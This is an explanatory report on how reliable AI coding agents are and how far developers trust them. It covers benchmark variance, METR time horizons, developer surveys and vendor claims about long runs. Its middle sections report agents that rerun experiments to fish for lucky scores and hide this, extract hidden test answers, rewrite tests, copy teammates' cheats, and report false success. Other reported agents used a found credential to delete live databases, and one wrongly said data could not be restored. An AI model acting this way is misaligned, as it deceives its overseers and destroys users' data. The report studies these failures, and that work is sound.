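| DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |

Given five tries at each task, Devstral-2 would solve about half the tasks every time, 27% only sometimes, and about a quarter not at all. If it had been like agent B, with the same 63.5% chance of solving each task, it would have solved over 99% at least once and only 10% all five times. So it was closer to agent A, but a user who saw it solve a task once could not be sure it would do so again.

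Attempts usually diverged early, often within the first few percent of the text, and then led to different solutions. Setting the randomness to zero did not make the runs identical, partly because of how the computers running the models divide up and round their calculations. It also lowered DeepSWE-preview's average in nano-agent from 31.4% to 20.4%, so some randomness evidently helped that model find solutions.

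A stable benchmark score can hide a lot of this variation. On 500 tasks, agent B would score between about 66% and 74% in nearly every run, although nobody could predict which tasks it would fail. *EvoWeb* (2026) ran newer Anthropic and OpenAI models three times each on a benchmark of 32 web applications. Claude Fable 5 was the most stable, with a standard deviation of 0.004 in its overall grade, compared with about 0.025 for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. Three runs give only a rough estimate of this spread, and the overall grade likewise does not show whether Fable 5 did well on the same applications each time.

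Results for single tasks can vary much more. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tested agents on business software rather than programming, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense claim in one run and 0.10 in another. A Doubao model scored 0.10 in all three runs. A user could reasonably retry the task with the Qwen model, but retrying it with the Doubao model would probably waste time.

Small improvements are therefore hard to detect. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to testing agents, describes an experiment that reported scores to three decimal places although nobody had repeated a run. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that a fair comparison would need about nine runs of the whole benchmark to detect a gain of two points, and about 36 to detect a gain of one. The later study instead ran each pairing 52 times on a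 single task and graded the finished work rather than marking it pass or fail.

The models Bjarnason and colleagues tested were much weaker than the leading ones of late 2026. The stronger of the two in the table was also more consistent, so current agents may well vary less on tasks of this difficulty. But users give stronger agents harder work, and results may still vary on those tasks.

### Differences due to the harness

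Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the issues in nano-agent, a minimal harness that Bjarnason and colleagues wrote themselves, and 34.9% in R2E-Gym, which has more features. The gap of almost 29 points is nearly five times the largest spread they found between repeated runs. DeepSWE-preview, whose developers had trained it in R2E-Gym, did slightly better in that harness (34.4%) than in nano-agent (31.4%). A model may do best in the harness used to train it, but that can't fully explain Devstral-2's result, because nobody could have trained it in nano-agent.

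A model's published score is therefore a poor guide to how it will perform in a different product. A user who runs the same model in two editors is in effect using two agents and has to learn the weaknesses of each.

### Task length at 50% and 80% success

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how reliability falls as tasks get harder. Its staff estimate how long each task takes a skilled person, run the agent six times on each task, and fit a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% and 80% time horizons are the human times at which the predicted chance of success falls to 50% and 80%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that these horizons describe the difficulty of tasks, not how long the agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

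According to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, but an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes. Someone who wanted it to succeed four times in five would have had to give it tasks less than a fifth as long. METR also reports that, on tasks near its 50% horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Like Devstral-2, it resembled agent A on most tasks and agent B on a large minority.

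Horizons have grown quickly since then. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% success horizon at about 12 hours, up from about five hours for Opus 4.5, which had come out two and a half months earlier. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, warned against taking the 12 hours literally, because the plausible range ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had too few very long tasks to distinguish between the best models.

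METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in an update on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That length is presumably the 50% horizon, the one people usually quote. The models did worse where success was hard to check automatically. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

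In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimated an 80% success horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models available on 1 September. Naam extrapolated this figure from an index of general capability rather than measuring it on METR's tasks. The estimate was 133 times as long as the 80% horizon in data OpenAI had published about its own staff's use of agents, and 177 times as long as the one in Google's equivalent data. Those ratios imply real-world horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Part of the gap arises because the companies' staff were not all using the best model available. When Naam matched the models, the ratios fell to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

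Other figures from OpenAI also suggest that METR's tasks are easier for agents than ordinary research work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), as reported by Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, found that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs trained models. Success rates depend heavily on the kind of work, so a user who tracks results by type of task can delegate the types that agents do reliably and supervise the others closely.

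Naam's comparison is probably too harsh on the agents at the 80% level. Some real requests are impossible or too vague for anyone to complete, an objection Naam also considers. If 15% of requests are like that, an agent must succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If 20% are, it must complete all the others. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria, so very few should fail for this reason. But a user who leaves an agent alone with real requests will have some that are impossible or too vague, so the lower figures may be more realistic for that user.

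METR's own estimates depend on choices in the analysis. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that systematic errors in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the estimated doubling time changed by less than 10%. METR (2026), in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, suggested that 80% horizons should perhaps be about 20% longer, though increases of up to 50% were hard to rule out. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for AI. A small improvement in a model or a small error in the data could therefore move an 80% horizon a long way within that range.

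None of these figures covers the level of reliability a careful user might want before letting an agent do important work unsupervised. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

### Every's comparison of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex

The media and software company Every tried Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex in its own work before Anthropic and OpenAI released them on 5 February 2026. Shipper (2026), in *GPT-5.3 Codex vs. Opus 4.6*, judged that Opus's best work was better than Codex's but that its results varied more. Opus built a feature for one of Every's apps that the team had worked on intermittently for two months, but it sometimes reported success when it had failed, or made changes nobody had asked for. "You have to watch it," Shipper wrote. For reliable autonomous work, Shipper recommended the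 steadier Codex.

Every also gave both agents four building tasks of increasing difficulty, and scored Opus 9.25 out of 10 and Codex 7.5. Opus built all 11 features of the hardest, an online shop, while Codex left out the checkout. But Codex produced no build errors when redesigning an iOS app, while Opus produced many.

The judgement about variance is the least certain part of this comparison. The results table's row for consistency between runs contains placeholders instead of scores. Shipper's examples come from different tasks, and an agent that does very well on one task and badly on another may do the same next time, which would make it predictable to a user who knows its strengths. Each model ran in its own company's harness, Claude Code or Codex, so some of the difference may have come from the harnesses. The article is best read as the opinion of experienced users about two models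 that their makers have since replaced.

Later evidence does not support a lasting contrast between brilliant but erratic Anthropic models and steady OpenAI ones. In *EvoWeb*, Anthropic's Fable 5 was the most stable model, but two other Anthropic models were among the least stable. In November, Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

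### False success and weakened tests

A failed run wastes some of the user's time, but the harm can be much greater if the agent reports success, because the user may then build on the faulty result. This risk is greatest when the user was away during the run and has little besides the agent's report to judge the result by.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes such a case at Epoch AI. Owen and Bye asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 to invent a better way of training a model, gave each 3,000 hours of computing time, and compared the results with a recent method that researchers had developed. After adjusting for speed, Sol achieved 15% of that method's gain. Fable 5 achieved no improvement but claimed one.

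Both agents repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Their working notes show that they knew this would inflate the results, and Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its final report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Both reports also made the methods look more original than they were. Little in the reports was directly false, so a reader could have found the problem only by examining the runs.

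In effect, the agents reported their best attempt as if it were a typical one. If a new method changes nothing and scores vary at random, the best of ten runs averages about 1.5 standard deviations above the true mean. The same problem arises when a user asks an agent to speed up a program. If the user fixes the number of timing runs in advance and requires the median, as in the startup example above, the agent can't pick the luckiest run.

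Agents can also pass a test without doing the work. In June, METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had evaluated in the same harness. Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal what the hidden tests checked, and in another task it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate of Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, which makes such an unflattering finding more credible.

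Coding agents can do the same in ordinary projects by rewriting a test or writing code that returns only the answer the test expects. The user then sees all the tests pass, which is usually a sign that the work is done.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

When several agents work on a project, one agent's cheating can change what the others do. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), agents received programming problems with one faulty test that correct code failed. The instructions forbade the tricks that would have passed it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. Across 17 experiments, Vaid tested about 20,000 agents based on six commercial models, and ran additional tests on open models.

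Working alone, agents based on GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time. In teams, they could read a record of their teammates' code, which marked each submission as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. Other Anthropic models may behave differently, since Vaid tested only one and cites another study in which Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

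Some agents cheated without an example to follow. When Vaid told single agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. Among team agents that had an empty record and did not get that message, 4 of 68 cheated. This is a problem for delegation because careful delegators often tell an agent that the job is finished when the tests pass. They can reduce the risk by also telling it to stop and report any test that looks wrong, although the agents in this study already had instructions not to cheat.

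The cheat spread even when it was caught. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw them cheated anyway. These agents had seen code in the record that passed the test, however it was labeled. Warnings from honest agents worked better. In one experiment with a single cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Warnings reduced cheating much less once the cheat had been accepted into the record.

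Cheating also carried over from one problem to the next within a conversation. On a second problem, where the record was empty, the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem and 32% among those that had seen no submissions. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. So a user who discovers a cheat should probably start a new session as well as correct the code.

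In most of the experiments, Vaid planted the first cheat, and every problem had a test that honest work could not pass, so the results do not show how often cheating starts in real projects, where most tests are presumably sound. However, they show that agents that share their work are not independent. Agent B's 99% chance of at least one success in four tries depends on each try being independent, and four agents that read the same record may all make the same mistake.

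### Destroyed data

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from Replit had deleted an application's live database during a freeze, when he had told it to change nothing. The agent then said that the data could not be restored. Lemkin tried anyway and recovered it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would separate development databases from live ones.

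In April 2026, Jer Crane, the founder of the car-rental software company PocketOS, reported a similar loss with Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its credentials. It found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at the company's hosting provider. The volume held the live database and its backups. Crane said the deletion took nine seconds. The provider later recovered the data.

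Watching the agent would hardly have helped Crane, because nobody can read, understand and stop an action in nine seconds. A request for approval before the command might have helped, although people often approve dangerous commands and automated reviewers miss some. A key without delete permission and a backup stored elsewhere would have limited the damage even if everyone had overlooked the command.

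Users are unlikely to learn from ordinary testing how often failures such as data loss happen. A user who has run an agent 300 times without losing data can conclude only that the chance of a loss is probably below about 1% per run. At 20 runs a day, even a chance of one in 1,000 would mean a loss about every 50 working days.

### Changes in quality between versions

An agent's reliability can also change after a user has learned to trust it. On 23 April 2026, Anthropic traced weeks of complaints about Claude Code to three changes it had made. In early March, it had lowered the default amount of reasoning to reduce waiting times. Later that month, it introduced a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. In April, it added an instruction to keep answers short, which made the code worse. It had reversed or fixed all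 three by 20 April.

All three changes affected the product around the model, so users who kept using the same model could still get worse results. Anthropic attributed an earlier decline, in August and September 2025, to faults in the systems that ran its models.

Individual users can't easily tell a decline like this from bad luck. Suppose an agent's success rate falls from 70% to 60%. If a user gives each version 20 tasks, the worse version will do at least as well as the better one about three times in ten. Users can also have a run of failures when the agent hasn't gotten worse, which probably explains some complaints about new versions.

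Teams that delegate a lot of work can keep a fixed set of past tasks, with tests the agent can't edit, and run the whole set several times after each update. Even then, they will detect only fairly large declines. With 50 tasks and five runs of the set for each version, they would usually notice a fall in the success rate from 70% to 60%, but not a fall of two points.

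## How far developers trust coding agents

In 2026, most developers said they trusted AI tools only for low-risk work or when they could easily check the result. In practice, they were often less cautious. In June, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks turned off, and in a survey later that summer, 64% of developers said they often approved some kinds of action without looking closely. This behavior is compatible with limited trust, because people can let an agent act for other reasons.

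### Trust, permission and calibration

Stated trust is what developers say about an agent, and permission is what their settings and approvals let it do. Neither shows whether their trust is well calibrated, that is, whether they rely on the agent more where it is more reliable.

Suppose an agent gets 90% of its tests right but only 50% of its changes to a database's structure. A developer has 30 of each and time to check 30 of the 60. If the checks catch every fault, checking half of each kind misses nine faulty results on average, while checking every database change misses three. The developer catches more faults with the same effort by checking the agent's less reliable work first.

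Permission settings are a poor guide to how far developers trust a coding agent, because developers turn off prompts for different reasons and the settings file looks the same whatever the reason. One developer may have watched the agent do the same job 200 times without trouble. Another may have answered 80 prompts that day and stopped reading them, or have a release due that evening and no time to wait. A third may be running the agent in a disposable container, where a bad command can do little damage, so the developer needs little trust in it.

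### What developers say

The largest recent survey is Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), with 30,903 responses, of which 14,304 answered a question about trust in the output of AI tools and agents:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
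| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or does not use AI tools | 0.5% |

Two consecutive Stack Overflow surveys can't show whether developers' trust in AI rose, because the answer options changed between them. Stack Overflow reports a huge increase, from 31% to 87%, but the 87% combines four answers that express some trust, and someone with mixed feelings could now choose one of them. Counting only people who trust AI for "many tasks" gives 23%, which would look like a fall. Use did rise. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) reported that 84% of respondents in 2025 used AI tools or planned to, up from 76% a year earlier, although many had become less confident in the results.

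Respondents' habits fit their cautious answers. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of those who develop with AI use it to write code in areas they know and 61% use it to debug, but only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems. This may be partly because many developers don't run live systems. According to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026), respondents chose to take part, mostly after seeing the survey on Stack Overflow's channels, so they may not represent developers in general.

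In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked more specifically how much autonomy developers would give AI. They emailed 8,000 developers at Microsoft and received 1,193 responses, 448 of them usable. Participants wrote about where they wanted AI to play the biggest role over the next one to three years, and what they did not want it to handle. The researchers placed each answer on a five-level scale, from no AI involvement to AI that decides and acts alone. They focused on two boundaries. At the first, AI goes from only advising to producing work that takes effect only after the developer approves it. At the second, that approval becomes optional.

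Most developers accepted AI producing work under their oversight. They accepted less autonomy for design, for work with other people, and for tasks they saw as part of their professional identity. They were less likely to let AI act on a task when they felt accountable for it, and more willing to let AI make the decisions when they found the task demanding. Delegation is therefore not clear evidence of confidence in AI, because a task that is demanding for a person is not necessarily one that an agent does well.

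The sample probably overrepresents people with strong opinions, since the researchers dropped 412 participants whose written answers had too little content. Mostly the same team had earlier surveyed 860 Microsoft developers for *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026). Those developers wanted explicit limits on an AI system's authority, no more access than the job requires, a record of where its output came from, and a signal when it was uncertain.

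### Anthropic's study of Claude Code use

In both surveys, Microsoft asked developers what they would accept, whereas Anthropic's February 2026 study measured what users actually allowed. Users with 750 sessions in Claude Code used full automatic approval roughly twice as often as new users, but also interrupted the agent more often.

Anthropic suggests that trust builds steadily as people use the agent. However, the data on automatic approval cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so a user needed about five sessions a day to reach 750 by the time the study appeared. The experienced group therefore consists of very heavy users, who may have wanted fewer prompts from the start. People who came to distrust the agent may also have left before reaching 750 sessions. Following the same people over time would show how much of the increase in automatic approval came from users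 changing their minds.

More interruptions do not necessarily mean less trust. Users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of cases). In another 17%, they interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others had received enough help to continue alone, or wanted to do the next step themselves.

The study's best-known figure is the length of a turn at the 99.9th percentile, which only about one turn in 1,000 exceeds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, it grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds and nearly every percentile below the 99th changed little. A developer with 50 turns a day would have a turn that long about once in 20 working days. The increase therefore reflects the most ambitious use of Claude Code, and a few people with long jobs could have produced it.

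The longest turns grew smoothly in length across model releases, although better models alone should have produced jumps. Anthropic takes this as a sign that models can already handle more autonomy than people give them, which would also mean an untapped market. It acknowledges other possible causes, including harder tasks and product improvements. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users doubled within about a month.

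Claude also limited its own autonomy by stopping to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and only 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. This broad definition of clarification may explain why Baumann and colleagues found Claude Code asking in only about 3% of turns in the sessions described above. They also studied a different group of developers, who worked on open-source projects and had agreed to share their sessions. Anthropic warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

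Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) looked at who made the decisions in about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed them to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and about 20% of those about how to do it, such as the choice of files, code and commands.

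### Permission settings in mid-2026

Anthropic published newer figures in August, when it announced that auto mode would become the default. In June, 25% of interactive sessions started in the mode that bypasses permission checks. About 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Among active command-line users, 49.5% had written a rule that allowed some shell commands without a prompt, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

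Many of these rules allowed far more than they appeared to. A developer who is tired of approving test scripts may allow every command that starts with "python". But a Python program can delete files, send data over the network and start other programs, so an agent could delete a folder by writing a short script and running it without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules like the one for Python, which it considers nearly equivalent. It doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all active command-line users or only of those who had written rules. If they are shares of all active users, almost everyone who wrote a rule had effectively given the agent free use of the computer. If they are shares of those who had written rules, about half of that group had, or roughly a quarter of all active command-line users.

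OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. In April, Trębacz and colleagues wrote that a "sizable minority" of internal Codex users allowed all commands beginning with "python" to run outside the sandbox. One configuration file always allowed a command that starts another Codex agent with its safeguards off. Other users switched to Full Access mode, which removes the sandbox, or approved commands they did not fully understand.

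People at OpenAI presumably know more than most about what a coding agent can do, so ignorance is unlikely to explain all of this. Trębacz and colleagues blame frustration, because the default restrictions stopped the agent for mundane network requests and often made long background sessions impossible. Both companies published these findings while promoting an automated reviewer, so they had a reason to present manual approval as a failure. The settings are still better evidence than people's memories of their habits. They show that many users did not want to be asked for approval, but not how many believed the agent was safe.

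### How developers supervise agents

Developers can supervise an agent before and after a run, so fewer prompts do not have to mean less supervision. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found four kinds of oversight: setting limits and standing instructions in advance, planning the task with the agent, monitoring it as it works, and reviewing the result.

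The developers talked most about reviewing results and rarely monitored the agent as it worked. Most looked at its reasoning only when something prompted them to, such as an unusually long run. Dhanorkar and colleagues think this was because developers split the work into small tasks that finished quickly, so there was little to watch. Correcting an agent mid-run was also unreliable. One developer found that the agent did not get back on track after a correction, and preferred to stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

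The developers reviewed the result more closely when more was at stake. One approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, while another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype. Good calibration requires this sort of variation. But some of their shortcuts were riskier, such as treating passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, or a sensible plan as proof of what the agent had done. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and the interviews are more than a year old.

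Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers work with their usual coding agents instead of relying on the developers' descriptions. Each developer brought a task from an ongoing project, worked on it for about 40 minutes while thinking aloud, and then drew a diagram of how they supervised the agent. The researchers started from Thomas Sheridan's model of how people oversee autopilots and industrial robots, in which the supervisor plans, teaches, monitors, intervenes and learns. For coding agents, they arrived at seven stages: plan, monitor, wait, review, teach, fix by hand, and update assets.

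Waiting is a separate stage in this framework, which fits the finding that developers do not watch agents continuously. The last stage includes turning repeated advice into reusable guidance. When Park and colleagues applied the framework to Reddit discussions, they found developers putting more effort into planning, having other agents do some of the supervising, and building up this guidance. Like the interviews, the discussions show how experienced users organize their supervision but not how well it works.

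The best recent figures come from a survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) in *From Delegation to Action Approval*. They recruited current users of coding agents through social media and a paid research platform in August and September 2026, and kept 203 of 583 submissions after strict screening for duplicates, bots and careless answers. Half of the respondents used agents daily, and Claude Code was the most common agent.

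In this survey, 57% said that they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, far more than Dhanorkar and colleagues found a year earlier. Agents had started to take on longer jobs by the time of this survey, which gave developers more to watch, but respondents may also have counted an occasional glance as monitoring. The most common reasons for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or had changed more than they asked (51%). Only 34% named a risky or destructive command, so developers supervise mainly to get the result they want and secondarily to prevent damage.

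### Approving without looking

Wu and colleagues asked how often respondents approved seven kinds of action without close review. Respondents were most careful with secrets and other sensitive files, although 21% still often let the agent read them without close review. This share was highest, at 36%, for access to the internet and other connected services.

Developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code were not clearly more careful about approving its actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Code review can't make up for careless approval, because a command that sends a password to another server may leave no trace in the code. Only 20% of respondents kept or checked a log of the agent's actions.

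Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. People who give agents more access may see more go wrong; hearing about incidents is unlikely to make them careless. Still, the result suggests that trust is not the only reason developers approve actions without looking, since if it were, those who had heard of more failures should have done it less.

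Fatigue better explains some of this behavior. In the test of permission prompts described above, people refused dangerous commands less often as sessions went on. In this survey, 63% of respondents rated at least five of ten supervision tasks as very or extremely demanding, even though 83% said agents had reduced their workload.

Half of the respondents sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. A manager who sees these approvals in a log could easily mistake them for confidence in the agent. One developer complained that the AI added more work than it saved, but that "we are very pressured to use it". Respondents who approved such code more often also tended to feel more pressure to keep up with other people, but the correlation was weak, at about 0.2, and a single survey can't show which came first.

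A developer who has seen the same harmless request many times has little reason to study it again, so a quick approval is not always a mistake. Wu and colleagues treat approval without close review as a habit to explain rather than an error.

### Whether trust matches reliability

No study here compares each developer's trust in an agent with how often it succeeds on that developer's own tasks, which would directly test whether the trust is well calibrated. The indirect evidence is mixed.

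The most encouraging figures come from inside Anthropic, where employees intervened less as Claude Code improved, as they should. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But these users work for the company that makes the agent, and the company used a model to classify which sessions had succeeded.

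Anthropic also found that people who knew more about their task got more work out of each prompt. Claude took about 12 actions per prompt for users whom a model rated as experts and about five for novices. When Anthropic compared similar work, 28% to 33% of sessions by users with at least intermediate expertise ended in success backed by firm evidence, such as passing tests, compared with 15% of sessions by novices. When sessions ran into trouble, experts still met that standard 15% of the time and novices 4%.

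The people who handed over more per prompt also had better results, perhaps because they gave clearer instructions and noticed mistakes sooner. Part of this pattern may be circular, since the model rated both expertise and success from the same transcript, and a user may look more expert when the session goes well. Expertise here means knowledge of the particular task, not the number of sessions a person has had, so someone with 750 sessions may still be a novice in a programming language they have never used.

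Other evidence suggests that trust depends more on the developer than on the activity. Wu and colleagues had respondents rate how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities. Of these respondents, 53% gave agents high autonomy in testing and 34% in planning. But differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in the ratings, while differences between activities explained only 2.1%. The activity should matter more than that if developers set autonomy according to what agents generally do well.

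This is only suggestive, because the two factors left 70.3% unexplained. Some of that is measurement error, but some may come from developers who know that an agent writes good tests in one of their projects and poor documentation in another. Averages over activities would not show that these developers are well calibrated.

People are also less involved when tasks are harder. Anthropic estimated that, among developers who build their own agents on Claude, a person was involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Approving each step is less practical when a task has many, and the people with complex tasks may be more experienced. But agents fail more often on harder tasks, so a developer who watches less needs better tests or a closer review at the end.

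Developers can also misjudge how much an agent helps them. In METR's 2025 trial, which Wu and colleagues cite, experienced open-source developers believed AI tools had sped them up, but they took 19% longer to complete their tasks. The trial tested tools from early 2025, so it is weak evidence of how fast developers work with the agents of late 2026. It is still a reason to be careful with surveys, because the 83% who reported a lighter workload were relying on the same kind of impression.

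When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more autonomy, 66% of the 175 usable answers mentioned reliability, the most common demand. But 59% asked for something that would help even if the agent still made mistakes: a view of what it was doing and why, limits on what it could reach, or a way to undo the damage. One respondent would give an agent broad freedom if it could not easily cause "a large, silent failure". Developers already have reason to worry about this, as 41% said they often saw an agent report that a task was complete when parts were missing or broken.

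## What vendors claim about long unattended work

Developers who often see unfinished work reported as complete have reason to be wary when a vendor advertises that its agent worked alone for 24 or 30 hours. The length of a run does not show the quality of the result, and vendors rarely reported how often these runs succeeded, what they cost or how much help the agent received. Two large demonstrations from early 2026 are easier to judge because Cursor and Anthropic published the code and outsiders tested it.

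### What "worked for hours" can mean

Suppose an agent takes 12 hours to move a company's billing system to a new database, including nine hours waiting for slow tests, and an engineer would have needed two 40-hour weeks. The vendor could report 12 hours of work, or three if it counts only the time the model was running. It could also report the 80 hours a person would need, which is how METR measures tasks. A slower model would raise the first two figures without getting more done.

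The length of a run also depends on the harness. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by the Anthropic researcher Carlini, describes a harness that starts a new Claude Code session whenever the last one ends. It never stops by itself, although Claude once accidentally shut down the program that ran it. A long run can also be a sign that something has gone wrong. Carlini found that Claude had no sense of time and would spend hours running tests instead of making progress, and Lin, in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, admits that Cursor's agents "occasionally run for far too long".

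In an interview for *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026), OpenAI engineer Bill Chen called the length of tasks that a system can accomplish coherently and on its own a very good indicator of how intelligent and general it is. Most claims about hours omit whether the system accomplished the task in this way.

Outsiders could check a claim if the vendor stated:

- which kind of time it counted, and over how many attempts
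- the task, and what code, tests and specifications the agent had at the start
- the standard for success, and the share of attempts that met it
- everything people did during the work, including restarts and new tests
- the model, the harness and the total cost
- where to find the result, in a version that other people can run

### Devin's launch and the first outside trials

In March 2024, Cognition's *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* (Wu, 2024) said that Devin could carry out complex engineering tasks "requiring thousands of decisions". But Devin resolved only 13.86% of a random quarter of the GitHub issues in SWE-bench, though the previous best was 1.96%. Wu also wrote that Devin had done real jobs from Upwork, without saying how many it had tried.

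Devin became generally available in December 2024, and an engineer at the AI company Liquid AI immediately gave it ten tasks. According to *Testing Devin* (2024), Devin completed one, the simplest, and partly completed another, for $212. *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025), from the research lab Answer.AI, reports three successes, 14 failures and three unclear results in 20 tasks. The testers could not predict which tasks would work, and the time they lost trying to rescue failed attempts frustrated them most.

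Success rates of 10% and 15% are close to Devin's benchmark score of 13.86%. The tasks were not comparable and the trials were small, but a buyer in 2024 would evidently have learned more from that score than from the claim about thousands of decisions.

The Liquid AI engineer was happier with Devin by April 2025. *Thoughts on Devin after four months* (2025) compares Devin to having three to five interns for each engineer and calls $500 a month a good investment. The comparison stops at about five interns because the engineer has to finish Devin's work. Devin also still failed when a task became slightly more complex.

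### Claims of 24 and 30 hours

When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it wrote in *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5* that it had observed the model "maintaining focus for more than 30 hours on complex, multi-step tasks". It did not name a task or give a success rate or cost.

Other versions of the claim were stronger. Fortune's *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reported, citing Anthropic, that the model had built an entire application with minimal oversight in a 30-hour run, and gave seven hours as the limit for the earlier Opus 4. Anthropic's announcement also quoted a customer on "30+ hours of autonomous coding". *Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 Can Code Autonomously for 30+ Hours* (Crouse, 2025) identifies the customer as Sean Ward, chief executive of iGent AI. Staying focused, coding and finishing an application are different achievements, and in the announcement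 Anthropic itself claimed only the first.

OpenAI followed in November 2025, reporting in *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* that the model had worked on tasks for more than 24 hours in internal evaluations and promising that it would "ultimately deliver a successful result". The Decoder's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to handle engineering tasks that span twenty-four hours* noted that OpenAI gave no details of the work.

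OpenAI explained that such a run was possible because it had trained the model to keep working while Codex repeatedly summarized the session. However, each summary adds to the risk of losing an early instruction.

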